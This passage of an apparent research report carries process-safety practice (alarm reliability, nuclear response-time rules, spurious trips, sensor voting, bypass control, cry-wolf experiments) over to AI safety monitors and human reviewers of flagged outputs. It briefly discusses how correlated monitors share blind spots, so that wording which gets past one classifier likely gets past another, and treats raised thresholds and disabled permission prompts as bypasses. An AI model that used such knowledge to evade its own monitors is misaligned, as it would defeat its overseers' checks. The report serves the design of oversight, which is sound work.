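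HSE treats 0.1 as the typical probability of failure on demand (PFD) for an operator in a well-designed system. It thinks 0.01 may be achievable, but only if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that they work. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* also uses 0.1, which equals a tenfold risk reduction, as a threshold. If a plant relies on an alarm to cut the risk of a major accident by up to a factor of ten, the alarm needs more testing, training and paperwork than an ordinary one. If the plant claims a larger reduction, the alarm counts as part of a safety instrumented system that includes the operator.

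The factor of ten holds only under certain conditions, the first being that the safeguards fail independently. Otherwise, their PFDs can't simply be multiplied. Suppose the alarm has a PFD of 0.1 and the trip a PFD of 0.05. If they are independent, both fail in 0.5% of demands. But if they share a pressure sensor that is stuck 3% of the time, both fail in at least 3% of demands, which is at least six times as often. An alarm that runs on the ordinary control system has a similar weakness, because a fault in that system may both raise the pressure and disable the alarm.

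People can also be a shared weakness. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* notes that an operator's mistake can start a dangerous event. An analyst who then counts on the same operator to notice the mistake is probably overestimating the chance that they will.

The other conditions concern what happens when the alarm sounds. HSE repeats the advice of EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, that a safety alarm should look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay in view while it is active. The operator needs training, a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and enough time to carry it out. The company should also state how much work it expects the operator to handle and verify that this is realistic.

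Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to make sure that alarms they count as protection have a 90% chance of success. Both the operator and the equipment have to work. If the operator fails 10% of the time, the sensor 2%, the alarm display 1% and the valve 2%, the whole response fails about 14% of the time. This exceeds the 10% limit, even though the operator alone meets it.

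According to Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026), the main American guidelines on layer of protection analysis, published in 2001 and 2015, contain criteria for human responses but leave the team reviewing the hazards to decide whether to use an alarm at all. The institute thinks many organisations find this choice difficult because they are prejudiced against relying on people or don't trust their own teams' judgement.

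These conditions also show how far the q of 0.9 might apply to AI. In the worked example, at $10,000 per harm, alerts became cheaper than blocks once q passed about 0.83, so an alarm that met the plant standard would be cheaper than a block. But a reviewer who gets 1,009 flags a day, 99% of them false, is in a very different position from an operator who has one distinctive alarm and a practised response to it.

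### Process safety time

Process safety time is the interval between the moment something goes wrong and the accident that follows if nobody and nothing intervenes. It depends on the physics of the process. Suppose the vessel normally runs at 10 bar (about ten times atmospheric pressure) and may burst at 30 bar. The alarm sounds at 13 bar and the trip acts at 18 bar. The operator's time to prevent a trip then depends on how fast the pressure rises:

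| Pressure rise per minute | Process safety time | Alarm sounds after | Trip acts after | Time between alarm and trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bar | 200 minutes | 30 minutes | 80 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 bar | 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 bar | 2 minutes | 18 seconds | 48 seconds | 30 seconds |

During that time the operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it, and the process has to respond. Fifty minutes is probably enough for this, but thirty seconds is too short unless the operator is already watching the gauge with a hand on the valve.

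Five minutes is harder to judge, and designers may be tempted to count it as enough. In McMillan and Weiner's list of common design errors, Laskowski includes allowing too little process safety time for alarms. Setting the alarm at 11 bar would give the operator seven minutes, but ordinary fluctuations would then set it off more often. An AI operator faces the same tradeoff when lowering a monitor's threshold.

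Automatic systems also need time to act. Laskowski's rule in McMillan and Weiner is that the safety system should respond within half the process safety time, which is one minute in the fastest case above. The trip acts after 48 seconds, leaving the valve 12 seconds to close. A sensor coated with process material may react late, and some valves barely reduce the flow when they start to move, so the designer may have to set the trip below 18 bar.

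### The nuclear time rule

Nuclear regulators and engineers have turned this comparison into minimum times for designers. Under the 30-minute convention of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a plant's safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, and should then keep the plant safe for about that long without human help (*Early initiation of safety systems*, 2024).

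The time allowed for diagnosis starts when the control room receives a signal that the plant needs protection. Suppose the signal arrives one minute after a fault begins, and the operators need five minutes to start a pump. The designer has to allow 30 minutes for diagnosis, even if tests suggest that the operators could do it in ten, so they are assumed to begin starting the pump at minute 31 and finish at minute 36. If the plant needs the pump by minute 33, the designer could make it start automatically or enlarge the cooling water tank so that the pump isn't needed until later. If diagnosis is likely to take 40 minutes, the designer has to allow 40.

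ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute convention isn't based on a systematic study of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms at once and don't yet understand the situation, so the plant's safety shouldn't depend on their first decisions. During the 30 minutes, operators can still start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is correctly responding to a fault.

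European regulators use the same figure for reactors but count from the fault. If the signal takes four minutes to reach the control room, operators get four more minutes under the British convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. ONR (2026) has been consulting on a new edition of the principles that contain the British convention, and plans to publish that edition by the end of the year.

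The American criteria vary with the event. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), a standard from the American Nuclear Society also known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, gave designers a test for whether they could leave an action to an operator or had to automate it or redesign the system. The society revised it as ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the minimum times from the 1994 edition, where n is the number of separate manipulations the operator has to make:

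| How often the event occurs at one reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 + n minutes | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 + n minutes | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 + n minutes | 26 minutes |

These times draw on measurements of crews in simulators. They are longer for rarer events, presumably because crews have less experience with them. By this test, the five-minute window in the pressure vessel example would be too short even for the most common kind of event.

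Lee and colleagues argue that always assuming a 30-minute delay before operators respond can be too cautious. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system. Safety analyses for several Korean reactors assumed that operators would not respond to the break for 30 minutes. The US regulator accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which those reactors were based, and the 1994 criteria give 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how common the event is. Assuming a later response makes the calculated accident worse and reduces the calculated safety margin, although real operators might act much sooner.

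The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also found plants making the opposite mistake. Its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a rise in the number of plants that relied on operators in place of automatic systems without proper justification. The Prairie Island plant found that its emergency water intake might not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake. Its owner planned for operators to shut off less important uses of the water, and assumed they would have time because an ordinary canal would survive the earthquake for at least an hour. The canal was not designed to withstand an earthquake, and the commission took enforcement action.

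At Salem Unit 2, a new procedure gave operators 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply after a small pipe break. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could make the switch in time in the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so nobody had timed a crew dealing with it. The plant's analysis had also left out plausible operator errors.

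The NRC notice adds two restrictions that apply however much spare time operators have. Operators may take on a safety action only if one wrong manipulation would not push the plant beyond its design requirements. A plant also may not substitute operators for the automatic systems that protect its safety limits.

The current American standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants should calculate, validate and track the times their manual actions need. Salem's untested 11.3 minutes illustrates why validation matters.

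Automating every early action would still be expensive. NRC's *Item B-17* describes a 1982 attempt to estimate the benefit of automation. The analysts assumed that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators once in 100 during the stressful early period or once in 1,000 later. Automating half of the early operator actions and a fifth of the later ones would have cost about $72 million across 143 plants and avoided an estimated 7,800 person-rem of radiation exposure, or about $9,200 per person-rem. The analysts warned that a more detailed analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of ten or even a hundred. In 2000 the commission closed the issue without new requirements because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed the concern.

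### The plant rule and the safe state

Plants automate the response when time is short, the consequence is severe and engineers know a safe state to put the process in. A safe state is one in which the hazard is gone, such as a vessel with its inlet shut and its pressure falling. When an operator has plenty of time to respond, a good alarm may be enough. HSE advises against raising an alarm about anything that doesn't deserve an operator's attention, and suggests that a log entry may be enough for minor problems.

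A person can sometimes handle a fast fault if the response is simple enough. ONR's example is a crane driver, who may be relied on to react in much less than 30 minutes. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response to all of them is to stop the crane.

Stopping is not always safe. Klüver and colleagues point out that halting every movement is probably safe for a factory machine but may not be for an aircraft in flight, a moving car or a pacemaker. Process plants can also be at their most dangerous during shutdown or startup, according to Laskowski in McMillan and Weiner, and the stress makes equipment less reliable. This is partly why plants try hard to avoid spurious trips.

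If a chemical reaction gives off heat, cutting the power to everything could cause the accident that the trip was meant to prevent. When the stirrer stops, the mixture loses heat more slowly, and the reaction may run away. The protection may instead have to keep the cooling running or inject a chemical that slows the reaction. HSE calls these measures active, and it calls measures such as isolating equipment or removing its power passive. Active measures depend on supplies of electricity, water or compressed air, so the plant may need backup supplies, and engineers have to include supply failures when they calculate the PFD.

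The same approach can work for a system that contains AI. Myklebust and colleagues show a design, adapted from an international technical report, in which a supervisor compares an AI component's outputs with a known safe range. If an output falls outside that range, the supervisor can restrict the output or hand control to a simpler backup, which may be a person or a conventional program. The backup doesn't have to do everything the AI did, as long as it can bring the process to a safe state.

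## What do spurious trips cost, and how are they reduced?

A trip can be a mistake even when it puts a process in a safe state. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes three easily confused events. In a spurious operation, one component acts without a demand, for example when a shutdown valve closes because its air supply has leaked. In a spurious trip, the safety system carries out its whole function without a demand. In a spurious shutdown, part or all of the process stops. One event need not lead to the next. For example, if a trip requires two of three sensors to agree, a single false reading does not trip the system.

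### Where false trips come from

The same two engineers' lecture notes, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add up the false trips from three sources:

- **Internal failures.** A component breaks in the direction of a trip, such as a pressure sensor that sticks at a high reading.
- **False demands.** The equipment works, but it reacts to the wrong thing. A flame detector may take reflected sunlight for a fire, or correctly detect a flame that turns out to come from a welder.
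- **Detected dangerous failures.** A self-test finds a fault that would disable the protection, and the system trips because it can no longer protect the plant.

*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* points out that designing equipment to fail safely can make false trips more common. For example, a spring that shuts a valve when its air supply fails will do so even when the process is running normally, and the process will stop.

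Most false blocks by AI monitors are probably false demands, in which the classifier works as its developers built it but blocks a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, such as a toxicology student's question that looks like a poisoner's. Other false blocks come from internal failures, such as a monitor that crashes and blocks everything until someone restarts it. A repair fixes the crash, but the classifier will still block the next toxicology student's question.

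### Lost production and wear

A plant with 100 safety functions, each of which trips falsely once in 20 years, would have about five false trips a year. If each false trip stopped production for two days and a day's output were worth $500,000, the plant would lose $5 million a year.

The standard IEC 61508 classifies a spurious activation as a safe failure because the equipment normally ends up in its safe state, but OREDA, a reliability database for the oil and gas industry, classifies it as a critical failure because production stops. IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate the rate of spurious activations and consider it when choosing a design, but according to Lundteigen and Rausand it gives no method for doing so.

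Stopping and restarting also wear out equipment, because pipes cool and reheat, and pumps and compressors have to start from rest. A false trip can therefore make the next real breakdown happen sooner.

### The danger of stopping and restarting

Some false trips are dangerous in themselves. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving and a valve that closes a separator's outlet while oil and gas keep flowing into the vessel. More often, the danger comes from shutting the process down and restarting it.

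The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Safety Digest* repeats an industry estimate that incidents are five times more frequent during start-up than during normal operation. The estimate goes back to a 1992 collection of large property losses. Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, written by two ExxonMobil engineers, says that a typical refinery or petrochemical site spends less than 10% of its time in start-ups, shutdowns and other unusual states, but has more than half its incidents then. With exactly 10% of the time and 50% of the incidents, the hourly incident rate in those states would be nine times the rate during the rest of the time.

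The article takes its incident share from Duguid (2008), *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, which found that 45% of incidents happened while the plant was not in normal operation. The share was 50% in the 1970s and 47% in 2000–2005, so it hardly changed over three decades despite better control systems.

Insurers see a similar pattern in the most expensive accidents. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reviews 140 losses of more than $50 million each at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites, excluding natural disasters. It also quotes a 2016 analysis in which 57% of losses were mainly due to failures in how people ran the plant. Of those, 63%, or about 36% of all losses in the analysis, occurred during a transition such as a start-up or a switch between pieces of equipment.

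None of these figures separates restarts after false trips from planned start-ups, real emergencies and, in Duguid's case, maintenance. A restart after a false trip could be safer than average, because nobody has taken the equipment apart, or more dangerous, because nobody planned the stop and material may be left halfway through the process.

A 2001 accident at BP Amoco's plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, illustrates the second possibility, although no false trip caused it. Mechanical problems during a start-up sent an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic into a holding tank. The plastic gave off gas, foamed up and blocked the vent, so pressure built up. When workers began to open the tank twelve hours after the attempted start-up, the cover blew off and killed three of them.

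An operator can include this danger in B, the cost of a false block. If one restart in 10,000 led to a $100 million accident, the risk would add $10,000 to the expected cost of every false trip. But this shouldn't discourage people from stopping a plant when they have good reason to. Clarke recommends that companies never penalise operators for shutting down a unit because the situation has become too unclear for comfort.

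### Defeated protection

People sometimes disable protection that gets in their way, and a disabled trip won't work when it is needed. The best evidence is a survey of German factory machines, published in 2006 by the accident insurers' federation HVBG (since succeeded by DGUV). The survey collected 940 questionnaires in 2004, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices on machines in metalworking firms were permanently or temporarily defeated. The firms' own safety specialists estimated just under a third.

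Those are opinions about how common the practice is, but inspectors also filled in 202 questionnaires about defeated devices they had found or staff had pointed out. Defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average. In 69% of cases where workers had defeated a device for one particular task, they left it defeated during automatic running. The inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.2 on a six-point scale, while the machines' operators rated it at 2.5. The machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though the defeated device did not cause all of them.

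A follow-up, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, and permanently on 10%. The earlier figure of 37% is not directly comparable, because the first survey asked about devices in metalworking and the second about machines in many industries. For wood and metalworking firms alone, the later estimate was 39.6%. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, which probably attracted people interested in the subject.

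In the later survey, 33% of machines had defeated safeguards at firms whose managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% at other firms. Accidents caused by defeated safeguards had happened at 36.8% of the tolerant firms and 17.9% of the others. Tolerance may well encourage the practice, but causation could also run the other way, since managers are more likely to know about something that happens often.

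In the first survey, 43% of the reasons people gave for defeating safeguards were about saving time or raising output. Others complained that a guard blocked their view of the work. Of the machines whose guards were defeated for automatic running or setting up, 30–40% had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. False trips also waste time, so they probably create the same temptation, but neither survey measured how often they happened or how strong that temptation is. The surveys do suggest that people defeat less obstructive safeguards less often. In the second survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, against 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which workers find less of a hindrance.

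### Voting among sensors

Engineers can reduce false trips without weakening protection by installing several sensors and letting them vote. In one-out-of-two voting (1oo2), the system trips if either of two sensors detects danger. Two-out-of-two voting (2oo2) requires both to detect it, and two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) requires any two of three. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that two shutdown valves in series in a pipe always form a 1oo2 arrangement, because closing either one stops the flow.

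For a single sensor, the PFD is again about λT/2, where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the equivalents for groups of sensors. At time t after a test, the probability that a given sensor has failed is about λt. A 1oo2 pair stops protecting the plant only if both sensors have failed, which has probability (λt)². The pair's PFD is the average of this probability over the test interval, (λT)²/3. A 2oo3 group stops protecting the plant when any two sensors have failed. There are three such pairs, so its PFD is three times as high, or (λT)².

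Let s be the rate at which each sensor gives a false signal and r the time needed to repair it. A 1oo2 pair trips falsely whenever either sensor gives a false signal, so its false trip rate is 2s. In a 2oo3 group, first false signals occur at a rate of 3s, but the plant trips only if one of the other two sensors also gives a false signal before the first is repaired. The probability of that is 2sr, so the false trip rate is 3s × 2sr = 6s²r.

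Suppose each sensor develops a hidden dangerous failure once in 50 years (λ = 0.02) and a false signal once in 20 years (s = 0.05). The plant tests the sensors yearly and takes 8 hours, or about 0.0009 years, to repair one:

| Voting | PFD formula | PFD | False-trip formula | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.05 |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.10 |
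| 2oo2 | λT | 0.02 | 2s²r | 0.000005 |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²r | 0.000014 |

With two sensors, the designer can reduce either failures on demand or false trips, but not both. The 1oo2 pair is 75 times less likely than a single sensor to fail on demand, but it trips falsely twice as often. The 2oo2 pair almost never trips falsely, but it is twice as likely to fail on demand. Adding a third sensor reduces both problems, because a 2oo3 group can tolerate one failure of either kind. It is 25 times less likely than a single sensor to fail on demand, and it trips falsely about once in 73,000 years.

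### When sensors fail together

A figure like 73,000 years is suspect because it assumes that sensors fail independently. The same technician may have calibrated three identical sensors using the same faulty instructions, so that all three fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they usually model it by assuming that a fraction β of each sensor's failures affects the whole group at once. The group then behaves as if it had an extra component that it cannot outvote, with a hidden failure rate of βλ. This adds βλT/2 to the PFD and, in a 2oo3 group, βs to the false-trip rate.

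If the sensors share 10% of both kinds of failure, the example changes as follows:

| Voting | PFD, independent | PFD, 10% shared | False trips per year, independent | False trips per year, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.000014 | 0.005 |

Shared failures now account for about 90% of the 1oo2 pair's PFD, 76% of the 2oo3 group's PFD and nearly all of the 2oo3 group's false trips. The 2oo3 group trips falsely once in 200 years. That is a tenth as often as one sensor, but the formula for independent failures gave an improvement of more than 3,000 times. Counting only the sensors, both arrangements also drop from SIL 3 to SIL 2. The 1oo2 pair loses most of its PFD advantage over the 2oo3 group, so 2oo3 is more attractive wherever false trips are expensive.

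A β of 10% may be optimistic. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with staff to find which shared a cause. They recommended a β between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment. For instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, they recommended 15%, compared with 6% in a 2013 industry handbook. In the example, raising β from 6% to 15% increases the PFD of the 1oo2 pair from about 0.0007 to 0.0016. The values varied widely between installations, so a plant's own records are a better guide than any average.

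Hauge and colleagues studied hidden dangerous failures, and the shared fraction may differ for false trips. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a stuck actuator, the part that moves a valve, can stop the valve from closing on demand but can't make it close too early. Voting also does little against a false demand that reaches every sensor. For example, three flame detectors facing the same sunlit window may all report a fire.

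The best remedy is to use different technologies, so that one fault or event is unlikely to affect them all. According to Lundteigen, Norway's offshore rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment, and the guidance to those rules suggests using a different technology for each. Companies usually combine an instrumented shutdown system with a mechanical relief valve. Where identical devices are unavoidable, Lundteigen recommends paying more attention to training, maintenance procedures and the analysis of past failures.

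### Two AI monitors

The same reasoning applies to AI monitors, except in the timing of false signals. In a plant, two false signals cause a spurious trip only if they overlap during a repair, which is rare when repairs take hours. Two AI monitors judge the same output at nearly the same moment, so their rate of spurious trips depends on how often they make the same mistake about it.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the system blocks an output when either monitor flags it, it misses 1% of harmful outputs (10% of 10%) and blocks about 2% of harmless ones. If it blocks only when both monitors flag the output, it blocks 0.01% of harmless outputs but misses 19% of harmful ones, because a harmful output gets through if either monitor misses it.

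The errors are unlikely to be independent if the monitors are built on similar models. Two models trained on much the same text, with similar examples of what counts as harmful, will tend to find the same questions suspicious. Both may flag the toxicology student. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past one of them has a good chance of getting past the other. The table shows what happens if 10% of each monitor's errors come from cases that fool every monitor in the group:

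| System blocks when | Harm missed, independent | Harm missed, 10% shared | False blocks, independent | False blocks, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor flags | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two flags | 1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Both of two flag | 19% | 18% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Two of three flag | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

In the earlier worked example, with a million outputs a day and 10 of them harmful, a single monitor like this would block about 10,000 harmless outputs. Requiring two independent monitors to agree would cut that to 100 and still catch 8 of the 10 harmful outputs on average. If the monitors share a tenth of their errors, they would block about 1,100 harmless outputs, still far fewer than 10,000. But if they share all their errors, the second monitor adds cost and delay without any benefit.

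An operator can check for this before relying on a vote. If each of two monitors flags 1% of a large sample of harmless outputs, and their errors are independent, both should flag about one output in 10,000. If both flag one in 200, they share around half their false alarms. The operator could then replace one of them with something that works differently, such as a probe of the model's internal activations or a fixed rule about which tools an agent may use. The new pair might still share some false alarms, so the operator would have to measure the overlap again.

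### Controlling bypasses

Plants can't forbid bypasses altogether, because people need to test and repair safety equipment, and some processes can't start with every trip active. A low-flow trip on a pump, for example, would stop the pump before the flow could build up. Plants usually require each bypass to be authorised, limited in time, recorded and covered by substitute protection.

Weak authorisation of bypasses contributed to an explosion at Formosa Plastics' factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, in 2004. Each reactor had an interlock that kept its bottom valve shut while its pressure exceeded 10 psi. A previous owner had added an emergency bypass, which workers operated by connecting an air hose. As Clarke recounts, a worker who was cleaning one reactor apparently went to another by mistake, could not open its valve and used the bypass. That reactor was full of flammable vinyl chloride,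 and the explosion killed five people. The interlock had worked correctly, but it would have looked faulty to someone who believed the reactor was empty.

The site's rules required a supervisor to authorise the bypass, but nobody had to watch it being used. A 1992 safety review had recommended direct supervision and sturdier equipment. Formosa later removed the group leader position, which included overseeing the bypass procedure. An approval adds little protection unless the approver checks the state of the equipment, since the person asking may be wrong about it.

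A time limit matters because every hour of bypass adds to the PFD. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 is already out of action for about 88 hours a year, so bypassing it for another 88 would double its PFD. Automatic expiry also keeps workers from leaving devices defeated after a task, as they often did in the German factories.

Bypass records show the next shift what is disabled. In McMillan and Weiner, Laskowski's list of common operating failures includes unmonitored bypass valves, the lack of any bypass policy, and trip points changed without a risk assessment. Raising a trip point to stop false trips is a partial bypass, and so is raising an AI monitor's threshold after users complain. Duguid proposes an annual audit to check whether staff have reinstated every safety instrument they took out of service, or replaced it with a more reliable system that does the same job. If the records show that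 staff keep bypassing the same trip, the trip probably needs redesigning.

Substitute protection can greatly reduce risk during long repairs. For a 1oo2 pair whose repairs take a month, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that disconnecting both devices during each repair adds about 0.0015 to the PFD. Leaving the healthy one connected adds about 0.00004, roughly 40 times less. Stopping the process during the repair adds nothing but requires another restart. The CSB advises against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting a start-up or shutdown, when incidents are most frequent.

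An AI company could manage exceptions to its monitors in the same way. If a biology filter keeps blocking a vaccine laboratory, the company could have a named employee check the laboratory's identity, lift the block for 90 days, log every output the filter would have stopped and send those flags to a reviewer. A user who switches off an agent's permission prompts also bypasses a safeguard, and might similarly replace that protection by letting the agent work only on a copy of the files.

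## Do false alarms make people stop responding?

A worker can defeat an alarm by ignoring it, but has to do something to defeat a trip. Psychologists call the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. If reviewers of AI alerts show this effect, then q, the chance that an alerted person stops the harm in time, will fall along with the monitor's precision. In experiments, the effect is clear when people can't check whether an alarm is true, but much weaker when they can check quickly and aren't too busy to do so.

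### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggests that people trust a warning system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. Meyer's *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004) develops the distinction using a cockpit light that warns of carburettor ice, which can stop the engine. A pilot who complies with the light treats it as a sign of ice when it comes on, and one who relies on it doesn't look for ice while it is off.

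In theory, false alarms should damage only compliance, which is people's willingness to act when an alarm sounds. If a smoke alarm detects every fire but also goes off for a lot of burnt toast, a cook has little reason to respond when it sounds but can still trust that there is no fire when it is silent. Misses should damage only reliance, which is people's willingness to assume that all is well when the alarm is silent. If the alarm never goes off for toast but misses half of all fires, the cook should still respond whenever it sounds, but should also check the stove while it is silent.

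Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. This happened in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no help, while others had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. Two of the three aids were right in only 60% of trials, but they made opposite mistakes:

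| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid raised an alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms, however, made students respond more than twice as slowly as those with no aid. They still reported 93% of the real failures, but they seem to have checked the gauge before believing the alarm. Even so, they wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms.

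False alarms also damaged reliance, which the theory did not predict. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, and the experimenters had told students which kind of mistake to expect, so the students could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm. But their joystick work suffered even before any alarm in a trial. Their average error was 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect aid or none. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people decide the whole system is unreliable. Another possible explanation is that 72 spoken alarms are distracting.

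Each group had only eight students, and failures were far more common than harmful outputs usually are in an AI service. But the experiment suggests that a bad monitor can be worse than none. Wickens and Dixon (2007) reached a similar conclusion in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, which pooled 20 studies. On average, people did worse with an aid than without one if the aid was right less than about 70% of the time.

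That 70% covers all of an aid's judgements, including the cases where it raises no alarm, so it is easy to misapply to AI monitors. The monitor in the worked example, which flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, is right about 99.9% of the time by this measure, yet fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. People who receive only the alarms will judge the monitor mainly by the share of alarms that are true.

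### How people answer alarms they can't check

*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people left their main task to answer a warning. The experimenters paid bonuses for accurate work on the main task and for fast responses to warnings, and varied the share of warnings that were true. When most warnings were true, people answered quickly. When few were true, they mostly answered slowly. In the middle range, responses were either quick or slow, and few fell in between. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were still quick when 39% of warnings were true, but most were slow at 25%.

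Getty and colleagues found that these strategies were close to optimal, given how the experiment paid participants. If three warnings in four are false and the main task pays well, it makes sense for people to finish what they're doing before responding, so a slow response isn't necessarily lazy. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant won't change this unless the employer also changes what reviewers gain or lose by responding.

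People are less sensible about which alarms to answer. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding main task and alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. About 10% followed an all-or-nothing strategy.

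Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy. Suppose 25% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 25% of them. The person answers 25% of the true alarms and ignores 75% of the false ones, so the share of correct decisions is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 62.5%. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If missing a real event is much worse than answering a false alarm, the person should answer every alarm, since matching misses three-quarters of the real events. Unless answering every alarm and ignoring every alarm would do equal expected harm, one of them is always better than matching.

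Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarms on 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers of the finished product, and the students had about five seconds to decide whether to send each one for rework. The system flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The experimenters varied the alarm's precision from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were bad, without altering the detector.

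When at least 70% of alarms were true, students acted on almost all of them. When 10% were true, they acted on about 16% in the second half of the experiment. Individual students varied widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. An operator who estimates q from a team's average may therefore have reviewers who range from checking every alarm to checking almost none.

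These students, unlike those in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, didn't become more suspicious of silence when false alarms were common. They stopped relying on silence mainly when the alarm often missed real problems. So there is stronger evidence that false alarms reduce compliance than that they cause a wider loss of trust.

### What changes when people can check

In three further experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students look up the true state of a container before deciding. Checking took time away from another task. The contrast is clearest for the worst alarm, which was false nine times out of ten:

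| Experiment | Students | Checking | Usual response to the worst alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Ignore it |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check it |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check it |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, but with an extra task | Ignore it |

The second experiment nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. No student ignored more than 90% of the alarms at the two lowest levels of precision. Students with the least precise alarm made the correct decision about 98% of the time when it sounded, compared with 82% for students whose alarms were true 70% of the time. The students with more precise alarms did worse because they trusted them without checking.

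Acting on an alarm that is 90% reliable carries the same 10% risk of a mistake as ignoring one that is 10% reliable, and the experiment penalized both mistakes equally. Students often accepted the first risk but checked to avoid the second, perhaps because missing a bad container felt worse than reworking a good one.

Their caution slowed their work on the other task. At the three lower levels of precision, students who could check completed about 61 orders on average, while those in the first experiment completed about 75. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment made people check less, and three of the 12 students with the worst alarm ignored more than 90% of its warnings. Nearly doubling the length of each check had made much less difference. This suggests that giving reviewers less other work may help more than giving them a faster tool.

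None of these experiments tested an alarm as imprecise as the monitor in the worked example. Students kept checking alarms for the length of an experiment when one in ten was true. They might not have kept checking for months if fewer than one in a hundred had been true.

### Air traffic controllers

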